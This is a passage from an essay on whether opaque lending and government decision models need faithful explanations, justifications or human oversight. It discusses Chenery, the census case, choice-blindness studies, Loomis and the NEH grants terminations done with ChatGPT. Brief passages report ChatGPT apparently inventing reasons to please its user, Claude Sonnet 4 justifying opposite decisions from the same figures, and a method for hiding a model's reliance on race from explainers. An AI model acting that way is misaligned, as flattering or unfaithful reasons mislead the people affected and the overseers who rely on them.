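They are probably too pessimistic about due process. If a letter correctly names heavy credit use as a factor, the applicant can check her credit record for errors, even if the letter leaves out many other factors. The law also doesn't always require reasons. Jurors, for example, don't have to explain their verdicts, and the legal system relies on their deliberations to restrain them.

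### When a court rejects the reason

In American administrative law, a court may uphold an agency's action only for the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court set this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A company's managers had bought some of its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company, although other holders could. It said principles from earlier court decisions required the refusal.

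The Supreme Court disagreed with the Commission about the earlier decisions. In court, the Commission also defended its order by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission hadn't relied on when it made the order. The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time basing it on that experience. The Court upheld the new order in 1947.

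The *Chenery* rule stops an agency's lawyers from replacing a bad reason with a better one after somebody sues. It leaves the decision with the officials Congress authorised to make it. But courts applying the rule don't ordinarily ask whether those officials were sincere.

The Supreme Court considered whether an official's stated reason was his real one in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the record showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court held that the evidence before Ross could support adding the question, but it sent the decision back because his stated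 reason seemed contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons.

So a permissible decision with a respectable stated reason can still fail if that reason is a pretext. But the Court accepted that officials may also have unstated reasons, including political ones, alongside the reasons they give.

Neither rule transfers directly to a model. Ross had motives, and the judges could compare his explanation with his department's record of how the decision developed. A credit-scoring model has no motives to conceal and leaves no such record of deliberation. A letter based on LIME could be as wrong as Ross's explanation without anyone having tried to deceive the applicant. A court that looked only for a pretext would find none and might let a badly unfaithful explanation stand. It would need tests of the model to discover the problem.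 The rules also don't bind private lenders, because they aren't federal agencies.

The people who choose a model, its target and its threshold can have motives to hide. Someone who used Slack and colleagues' method to hide a model's reliance on race would be offering a pretext in the ordinary sense. A version of *Chenery* could also help, by having reviewers hold an agency to the explanation in its original letter. The agency then couldn't switch from LIME to SHAP when the first explanation proved awkward, though that first explanation might still be false.

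### Do people know their own reasons?

Asking all this of machines may seem unfair, because people often don't know why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of them said no.

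In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues published the first *choice-blindness* experiment. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three occasions, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately about 13% of the time. Including those who later said they had suspected something, the total was no more than 26%. Some of the others explained their choice by citing details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

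John Zerilli and colleagues drew on findings like these in 2019 to argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. People accept the reasons humans give for their decisions, even though humans often can't report what caused those decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argued that machine decisions are no more opaque than human ones, so the same kind of reasons should be enough for machines. Zerilli has since proposed testing whether a machine's explanations predict its outputs at least as well as human explanations predict human decisions.

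The experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices, but not how often a loan officer does this with a file and a written policy in front of her. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to prefer any of them, so almost any reason they give will be a rationalisation. The choice blindness experiments are even less like the loan officer's case, because the participants were explaining choices they hadn't made.

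Lazar replies that institutions can explain decisions without knowing anyone's private motives. They can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and whether they treated like cases alike. A lender that uses a model can often do this too, so on Lazar's view there is no double standard.

Babic and Cohen defend the difference in standards. Judges may be unable to identify their real motives, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But a lender can choose a model whose actual reasons it can state. The argument holds only where such a model would be adequate for the task. They wouldn't require readable models everywhere, but they tentatively support prohibiting opaque ones in some cases involving democratic freedoms or procedural justice.

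There is also a practical reason to hold models to a higher standard than people. An auditor can give a model thousands of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. Few loan officers would agree to this, and those who did would soon work out what the auditor was testing. If false reasons are easier to detect in models than in people, it seems sensible to look for them there.

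### Living up to a reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, answers the double-standard argument differently. When people give a reason, they also commit themselves to acting on it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires somebody equally inexperienced. She therefore tries to make her later decisions fit her explanation, which becomes a better guide to them even if it was wrong at first.

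Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants saw the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback about their answer, which many didn't notice. The resulting change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for the answer that wasn't theirs.

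A post-hoc explanation of a model normally doesn't change how the model makes later decisions. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while its explanation cites age. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer fixes it, whereas a person who gave the same explanation might start to pay attention to age.

This reply is useful mainly for future decisions. The applicant whom the lender refused because of her postcode still has a false explanation, whatever the lender does next. Adopting a new reason also doesn't remove the old one, so the person in Peters's example might start using age and still use ethnicity. The follow-up experiments measured whether people stuck to their choices and attitudes, not whether the stated reasons had started to guide new decisions.

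Peters adds that people rarely accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, and he takes this as a sign that they mostly act on them. But such criticism might also be rare because nobody checks. Refused applicants don't usually compare letters, and Babic and Cohen's judge could carry on for years before anyone compared his sentences. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine decisions, particularly in fields such as medicine and law where people check one another's work. He knew of no study that compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions.

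Peters also argues that human intuition can originate in explicit reasoning. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis without remembering why, but the habit may have begun as reasoning that her teachers checked. A neural network instead finds its own patterns in the data. As Peters acknowledges, training can also turn stereotypes into habits, so whether this origin is reassuring depends on what the doctor learned.

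Someone can also make the commitment for the machine. A lender could treat every reason in its letters as a rule for later applicants, and override the model whenever its output broke one. The lender's explanations would then constrain its decisions in the way Peters describes, and applicants could hold the lender to them. But Peters points out that making a complicated model follow its simpler explanations would lose some of the accuracy that people use such models for.

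## Can a decision be justified without knowing the model's reasons?

A lender could leave its model unchanged and make sure there is a good reason for each refusal, whether or not the model relied on it. Suppose it has a lawful written policy of refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. Ana earns 2,500 a month and pays 1,100 towards debts, a ratio of 44%. The lender refuses her and cites the limit, but its model marked her down mainly for her postcode. People who think a good reason is all she needs would accept this refusal, and a few of them think learning about the postcode would add nothing of value.

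### Two kinds of reason

A *motivating reason* moves someone to act, whereas a *normative reason* counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved anyone. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the difference with John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could infect somebody and his doctor could have tested him instead.

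The same consideration can be both a motivating reason and a normative one. If a loan officer refuses Ana because her debts are too high for her income, and that is a good ground for refusing, her debt level is both. A model has no motives, so the nearest equivalent to a motivating reason is whatever its output depended on. In Ana's case, the output depended mainly on her postcode, while the normative reason is her debt ratio.

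Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which someone arrives at an idea, and the *context of justification*, in which others assess the case for it. A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but other chemists will accept it only if experiments support it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies the distinction to judges. Intuition or bias may lead a judge to a result, but the judge uses legal sources to defend it in the written judgment. Górski thinks technical explanations of models are often like a report of which neurons fired in the judge's brain, which nobody expects a judgment to include.

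According to Babic and colleagues, American appeals courts also work this way. They ask whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, even if they suspect that the judge, for instance a former prosecutor, simply favours the police. Babic and colleagues allow for extreme exceptions, such as a bribe. But in the census case, the Supreme Court rejected a respectable reason because it seemed contrived.

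### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. People trust paracetamol, for example, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. On this view, people trust a drug mostly because of clinical trials and credible regulators.

Understanding a formula can also destroy trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent formula, simple enough for anyone to follow, that ranks patients who need a kidney. It weighs all the right factors, but then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, so nobody should trust it.

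They therefore want people to justify how the use of a model distributes expected benefits and harms. For kidney allocation, this means arguing about need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life gained, and about whether some factors, such as race, should never count. They are sceptical about automating this work, because the facts a model learns from can't determine which moral principle to adopt. They would require a justification for decisions about scarce medical care but not for every automated stock trade, and they suggest letting people apply for one in cases that fall in between.

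The comparison with paracetamol shows only that people can reasonably rely on something they don't understand. The packet doesn't give a false account of how the drug works, whereas "we refused you because of your debts" is false if the model based its output on postcode. The lender could instead write, "Your debt payments exceed 40% of your income, and we don't lend above that limit." This justifies the refusal without claiming to describe the model, but it is true only if the lender doesn't lend to anyone above that limit.

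### A reason the applicant can use

Górski starts from what a refused applicant can do with the information she gets. Banks use technical explanations mainly to improve their models. When banks pass these explanations on to customers, they tend to say too little, such as that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights that customers can't connect to their own situation. In research Górski cites, even lawyers weren't sure how to interpret texts in which a program had highlighted the passages that mattered most to its classification. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", because the bank formally complies with the law without helping anyone.

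He wants the bank to give a legal justification, which sets out the facts, the relevant terms of the law and the contract, and an argument leading from them to the refusal. He compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in court. A Polish court doesn't have to follow the expert, and if it does, it can't justify its ruling just by citing the expert's conclusion. Ana's letter would state her income and debts, quote the limit and show the calculation. If she had paid off one of the debts last month, she would know which figure to dispute. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise hold that people need to know a decision's rationale, as well as how the system works, to contest it.

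Górski makes a good case that technical explanations aren't enough, but it doesn't follow that the lender may keep quiet about the postcode. The right he defends, which he also reads into the EU's consumer credit directive, includes both a technical explanation and a legal justification. He cites European guidelines that call for naming the categories of data used and saying why they are relevant. A lender that followed them would have to mention the postcode and defend its use.

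### Would the true explanation help?

Some philosophers go further and argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation lacks the value people claim for it. Models often rely on proxies, which correlate with what matters. For example, a health system might use a patient's expected costs as a proxy for medical need. A full account of how the model predicts costs wouldn't show whether costs are a good guide to need.

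A decision based on a proxy can still be correct. Ana's debts exceed the limit whatever inputs the model used. If her ratio were 32%, she could object that the lender had no good grounds for refusing her, without knowing about the postcode. An explanation citing the postcode wouldn't help her plan either, because paying off a debt is easier than moving house.

This argument is mostly right about whether a single refusal is correct, but the point about planning depends on the lender acting on its justification. If the lender keeps following the model, Ana could get her ratio down to 38% and still be refused again. An investigator who knew about the postcode would also know which other decisions to look at.

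### The same limit for other people

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model approves everyone in the north of the city and refuses everyone in the south. Three other people apply.

| Applicant | Debt ratio | District | Model's decision | Decision under the 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 44% | South | refuse | refuse |
| Ben | 44% | North | approve | refuse |
| Carla | 32% | South | refuse | approve |
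| Dan | 32% | North | approve | approve |

Refusing Ana a loan is correct under the limit, but Ben has the same ratio and gets one. Her refusal therefore can't be inferred from her letter alone.

Ana didn't qualify for the loan, but she can complain that the lender holds her to a limit it waives for people in the north. The lender could fix this by refusing Ben, which wouldn't get Ana a loan, or by dropping the limit, which would remove its ground for refusing her. If it does neither, the limit isn't really its policy. If the law imposed the limit, the lender would have to refuse Ana, and Ben's loan would be illegal. Carla's complaint is simpler, because she was within the limit and was still refused.

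### Judging by results

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, proposes looking at what a system's decisions do to people. Someone whose short loan history counted against her may want to know why it counted. It might be evidence of how responsibly she uses credit, or it might merely correlate with being less well off, which seems a less fair basis for refusing her. But she is asking about somebody's reasons for using loan history. A model has no reasons, and the company that uses it often keeps its reasons secret.

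Taylor compares her proposal to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which shifts attention from what misogynists think to what women face. Similarly, Taylor thinks people can object to a lending system because it consistently favours the rich, without tracing the cause. She concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes promotes fairness or protects people's autonomy. A regulator could act on a table of refusals by district, but Carla couldn't use it to work out how to get a loan.

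Results can also be evidence about the process that produced them. Babic and colleagues describe a kidney queue in which 50 white patients are all ahead of 50 Black patients. They suggest that even this order might be justifiable if coin flips had determined it. But a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so anyone who saw such a queue should doubt that the lottery was fair.

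### A reason for almost any refusal

The lender can't cite the debt limit against Carla, but it could look through her file for something else. Suppose it has 20 respectable grounds for refusal, each of which applies to 10% of applicants, independently of the others. At least one will apply to about 88% of applicants (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), so the lender could refuse nearly anyone it wanted to and still give a true and respectable reason.

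Górski suggests that a language model could in principle write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support it because language models can invent facts. A language model can also use the same debt ratio to justify opposite decisions, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues.

Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can give false justifications, but point out that requiring a justification at least exposes something to scrutiny. They discuss a clinic that treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that this leads to a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest first. Even if the final totals look balanced, the clinic should disclose the switch and may have to justify it.

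A stronger reply is to require the lender to announce its grounds beforehand and apply each one to everyone. A lender that did this with all 20 grounds would turn away 88% of its applicants, so it would soon drop most of the grounds. The rest would still be readable rules that override its model, which is more than a promise to find a good reason for each refusal.

### Discrimination that no letter reveals

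Now suppose the model is less crude, and 1,000 people with debts above the limit apply, half from each district. The model refuses 450 from the south and 200 from the north. Each of the 650 refusal letters correctly says that the applicant's debts exceed the limit, so an inspector could read them all without finding anything wrong. The unequal treatment shows up in the 350 approvals, which nobody asks the lender to justify. Of these, 300 went to applicants from the north.

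The best reply is to compare results across many cases. Buijsman recounts Maya Krishnan's argument that outcome data are enough to identify bias, and that developers can reduce it without being able to explain the model. Here, the lender refused 90% of over-limit applicants in the south and 40% in the north. That gap could have a cause other than bias, such as larger savings in the north, so an auditor might also rerun a set of applications with only the postcode changed.

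This would work, and nobody would need an explanation of Ana's refusal. But changing the postcode is a way to find out what the model depends on. The letters don't need to include explanations, but someone still has to investigate what affects the model's decisions. That person needs access to the approvals, which Ana doesn't have, and has to think of testing the postcode.

### Right on average

Some defenders of opaque models hold that a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it is reliable. Buijsman connects this view to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure consistently.

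Carla could answer that a model which is right in 95 out of 100 refusals is wrong in five, and that its record doesn't show whether hers is one of them. A defendant also has a lawyer, can see the evidence and can often appeal. Those protections are part of the reason to accept a verdict, and a model's accuracy doesn't provide them. The model's record is also a poor guide if new applicants differ from those the lender tested it on.

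Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" for the question of whether to use a model. Developers and institutions have to show that the model is reliable, with experts checking the evidence. Justification also involves moral questions such as fairness. They treat contesting a single decision as a separate issue, in which the person affected has to find the error. On this account, a model's good record may justify using it without showing that Carla's refusal was right. Huang and Grote note that another philosopher, Dishaw, disagrees with their usage and holds that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision.

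Karlan and Kugelberg accept that people can detect some unjustified decisions only with an explanation, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. It is hard to know how rare they are, because they go undetected when no explanation is given.

A lender could treat Carla better by making each decision depend on whether its stated justification is correct. Once she showed that her ratio was 32% and that no other announced ground for denial applied, the lender would have to approve her whatever the model's score, and she wouldn't need to know the model's reasons.

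### Who notices the mistakes?

An accurate model doesn't guarantee that the people using it will make accurate decisions. Buijsman describes a study by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system's was different.

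People can also rely on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. Buijsman thinks explanations would help people judge when to follow a model, but the evidence he cites is mixed. Counterfactuals and lists of important features made little or no difference in several studies, and he suspects that these methods don't really make models easier to understand. But in a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers when researchers designed the explanations to make the answer easier to check.

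A defender of justifiability can use this evidence too. A loan officer needs Carla's income, her debts and the limit to notice that the model is wrong about her, and her postcode wouldn't help with the calculation. But an officer who checked Ana's file in the same way would approve the refusal without learning about Ben.

Buijsman proposes a different role for opaque models. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims with a high enough score. An employee assesses the rest without the system's help, and can therefore explain each rejection. If the lender did the same, an officer would apply the 40% limit to Ana, and her letter would give the real reason for her refusal. Ben would still get his loan, because the model would approve him before any officer saw his file.

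## Does a human decision-maker supply the missing reasons?

A lender that can't explain its model could use the model's scores only as advice and have a loan officer make the decisions. The officer reads each applicant's score along with the file. If Carla asks why the lender refused her, the officer can answer from the file. On this view, nobody needs to explain the model, just as nobody needs to explain a colleague's hunch, because the officer has her own reasons for the decision.

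The officer supplies the missing reasons only if she can reach a different result from the model's and has looked at enough besides the score to have a reason for doing so. Otherwise, the letter she signs is a post-hoc explanation of the model's output.

### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, the United States government ended more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. The grantees sued, and the evidence showed in unusual detail what a chatbot and people had each done. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

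The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Normally, panels of experts review each proposal, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the agency's chair decides. One official who had worked there for about two decades could recall the agency terminating only a couple of grants, in cases where the grantee had broken the terms.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 by how strongly they related to DEI and similar topics. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or reviewed humanities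 projects.

Fox looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

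"At all" is a low bar, and ChatGPT found that many unlikely projects cleared it.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
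| Designing a whaling museum's new pavilion | It creates an inclusive experience |
| Studying how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced city officials |

Nobody could derive these answers from the reasons. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because it would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". Anyone who saw only the second reason would have expected a no for the first project too. McMahon concluded that the difference was the first group's ethnicity.

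Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". DOGE eventually listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

### Who made the decision?

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, was the decision-maker by law. He received the lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April, he emailed Fox that a project should keep its funding if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded in the same email, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

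McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions. But when lawyers asked why DOGE had kept a grant for an encyclopedia of Virginia while ending others that also mentioned inclusiveness, he had no idea. McMahon took this as evidence that McDonald hadn't really made the decisions. She reasoned that an official who can't explain why some grants survived and others didn't isn't exercising meaningful authority over them.

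The letters gave other reasons. One version told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, that they had materially failed to comply with the grant terms, and that the agency was redirecting money to the President's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The claim of noncompliance was unsupported, because DOGE had made no findings about whether individual grantees had complied.

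The grantees learned about ChatGPT only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

### "The devil made me do it"

In court, the government suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as merely an "intermediary step". McMahon compared this defence to the excuse of a Flip Wilson character who said the devil had made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon therefore held that the classifications were the government's own.

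Fox did supply a reason for the decision, but it was unlawful and made things worse for the government. ChatGPT had classed a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an atrocity against Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. When lawyers asked Fox whether he agreed, he said yes, because the film was "focused on a singular race".

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The terminations violated the right to free speech, because they penalised grantees for views that DOGE thought they held and for their perceived association with the Biden administration. They violated equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits as criteria. And Congress had never given DOGE authority over the grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require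 it to pay out the money immediately.

The terminations would have been just as unlawful if every rationale had fully reported what produced ChatGPT's answer. The judge suspected that ChatGPT had invented reasons to please its user, but she didn't base the ruling on that. She also wrote that it didn't matter whether the DEI label fitted a particular grant, because the label led to the grant's termination either way. She didn't decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which American courts usually review an agency's reasoning and reject reasons it invents afterwards.

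So the ruling shows that a government is responsible for a model's classifications once it acts on them, and that an official doesn't make a decision his own just by signing it. It doesn't establish that officials must be able to explain the models they use for advice.

The ruling may not be final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, reports that the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and that the case was still open in late August. The agency has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026) reports that the scholarly associations among the plaintiffs have a separate appeal about closed offices and programmes.

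### A judge with other grounds

The grants case makes human oversight easy to criticize. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, so he was not really seeking a second opinion. A fairer test of human oversight would involve a conscientious official who knows the file.

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him a high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's maker kept its method secret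 and he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy.

The trial judge replied that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must include written warnings, among them that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

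This judge had the authority to decide, which McDonald lacked, and had much more to go on than the short description Fox had. Loomis could also dispute the judge's reasons. If the record of his history on supervision had been wrong, his lawyer could have pointed that out without knowing anything about COMPAS.

But other factors can support a sentence without fixing its length. Suppose a defendant's crime and record would justify anything from four to seven years. A judge who would have chosen four sees a high score and chooses six. Every stated reason is true, and together they support six years, but the judge added two years because of the score. The *Loomis* rule forbids this, but an appeals court can't detect it from the stated reasons. The judge might not notice it either, given how poorly people in the stocking and photograph experiments reported what had influenced them.

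The *Loomis* court therefore had to rely on the trial judge's word that the sentence would have been the same without the risk score. The judge may well have been right, but a single case can't settle it, because the judge can't sentence the same person again without having seen the score.

### Uber's drivers

Companies also point to the people involved in their decisions. Uber was fined 825 million euros in 2026 over driver deactivations, which cut drivers off from the app and so from their work. The role of Uber's staff in deactivations had already been an issue in a Dutch case, in which several drivers sued Uber after it accused them of fraud. Uber answered that employees had reviewed the evidence before it closed the accounts. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part was much more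 than symbolic.

The difference matters legally because European law treats a decision differently when software makes it alone. It also matters to the driver, because an employee who only confirms a fraud alert can tell him nothing except that there was an alert.

### Do people correct wrong advice?

An experiment can show the same cases to some people with a model's advice and to others without it, which the *Loomis* court couldn't do. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) did this for hiring, asking 528 people to choose among candidates of different races for 16 occupations. The researchers controlled résumé quality and indicated race through names and memberships. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, people favoured the same race in up to 90%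 of cases. The advice affected even some people who thought little of it.

These participants could easily have explained their choices. A recruiter could pick the candidate the model recommends and then honestly cite the candidate's experience, even though the recruiter would have picked someone else without the recommendation.

Professionals also seem to follow discriminatory recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, reports a similar experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from a system that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so having a person in charge didn't stop the discrimination.

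Unlike some studies, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) didn't find blind deference to machines. In its three Dutch experiments, people followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, they were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern didn't appear in the third, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse parents of benefits fraud, and the publicity may have made officials more careful.

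### Do explanations help them?

If officials follow bad advice because they can't see what is wrong with it, an explanation of the model might help. This would undercut the original argument, because officials would then need the explanation to have good reasons of their own.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Sometimes they also saw a model's diagnosis. Some models were deliberately biased. One, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without a model's help, the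 clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the normal ones did good. The explanations made a difference of only about two points, which could easily be chance. For the biased models, the highlights fell on areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't act on this clue. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that such models could be systematically biased, which suggests that training might help more than highlights.

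Explanations help more when they make the answer quick to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made it much easier to see whether the suggested route worked. The explanation didn't help when checking it took as much effort as solving the maze. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

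A loan officer can check a debt ratio against the file, but she can't look up whether the applicant will repay, and she can't learn it from a list of the features that most affected the score.

Across many tasks, adding a person to a model doesn't reliably improve decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. When people alone outperformed the AI, though, the combination tended to beat both. So an officer is most useful where she has relevant information that the model lacks, such as why an applicant missed two payments last spring.

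### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments rely on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 oversight policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to override it, and some require that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, which is to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors blame the officials who oversee them.

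The experiments largely support the first objection. The grants case only partly fits the second. McDonald's signature made the process look more lawful than it was, but in court the government blamed the software rather than McDonald.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and reject it.

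Others think human oversight can still work. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. McDonald lacked that power, while Fox had it but hadn't read the applications and wanted to find grants to cut. On this account, their failures are weak evidence of how an official who meets all four conditions would perform.

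Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers can be incompetent or biased and wants institutions to plan for it. He borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as having several people decide together, limiting their terms and letting courts review their work. These safeguards are a good answer to a single careless official but less convincing against the hiring results, because three recruiters who have all seen the same biased recommendation may all be swayed in the same direction.

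These replies differ from Green's position mainly on how often human oversight would pass a fair test. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions, and his critics don't claim that involving a person is enough.

A lender could test whether its officers' reasons are their own by slipping 100 old applications with deliberately wrong scores into their ordinary work and counting how many they correct. If they corrected 90, it would be reasonable to treat the reasons in their letters as their own. If they corrected 10, they would mostly be using the letters to defend the score. The lender could also have officers write down a decision and their reasons before they see the score, and record every change they make afterwards. An applicant who received the versions from before and after would know whether the score had changed the officer's mind, though she still wouldn't know why the model scored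 her as it did.

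## Would a fully open model settle which trade-offs are acceptable?

An organisation can close most of the gap between a model and its stated reasons by choosing a readable model and letting outsiders examine it. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city disclosed the code and documents to journalists who asked for them. In November 2023 it dropped the project because it couldn't rule out that the model discriminated. People who knew the model well still disagreed about whether the city should have tried it.

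### How Smart Check worked

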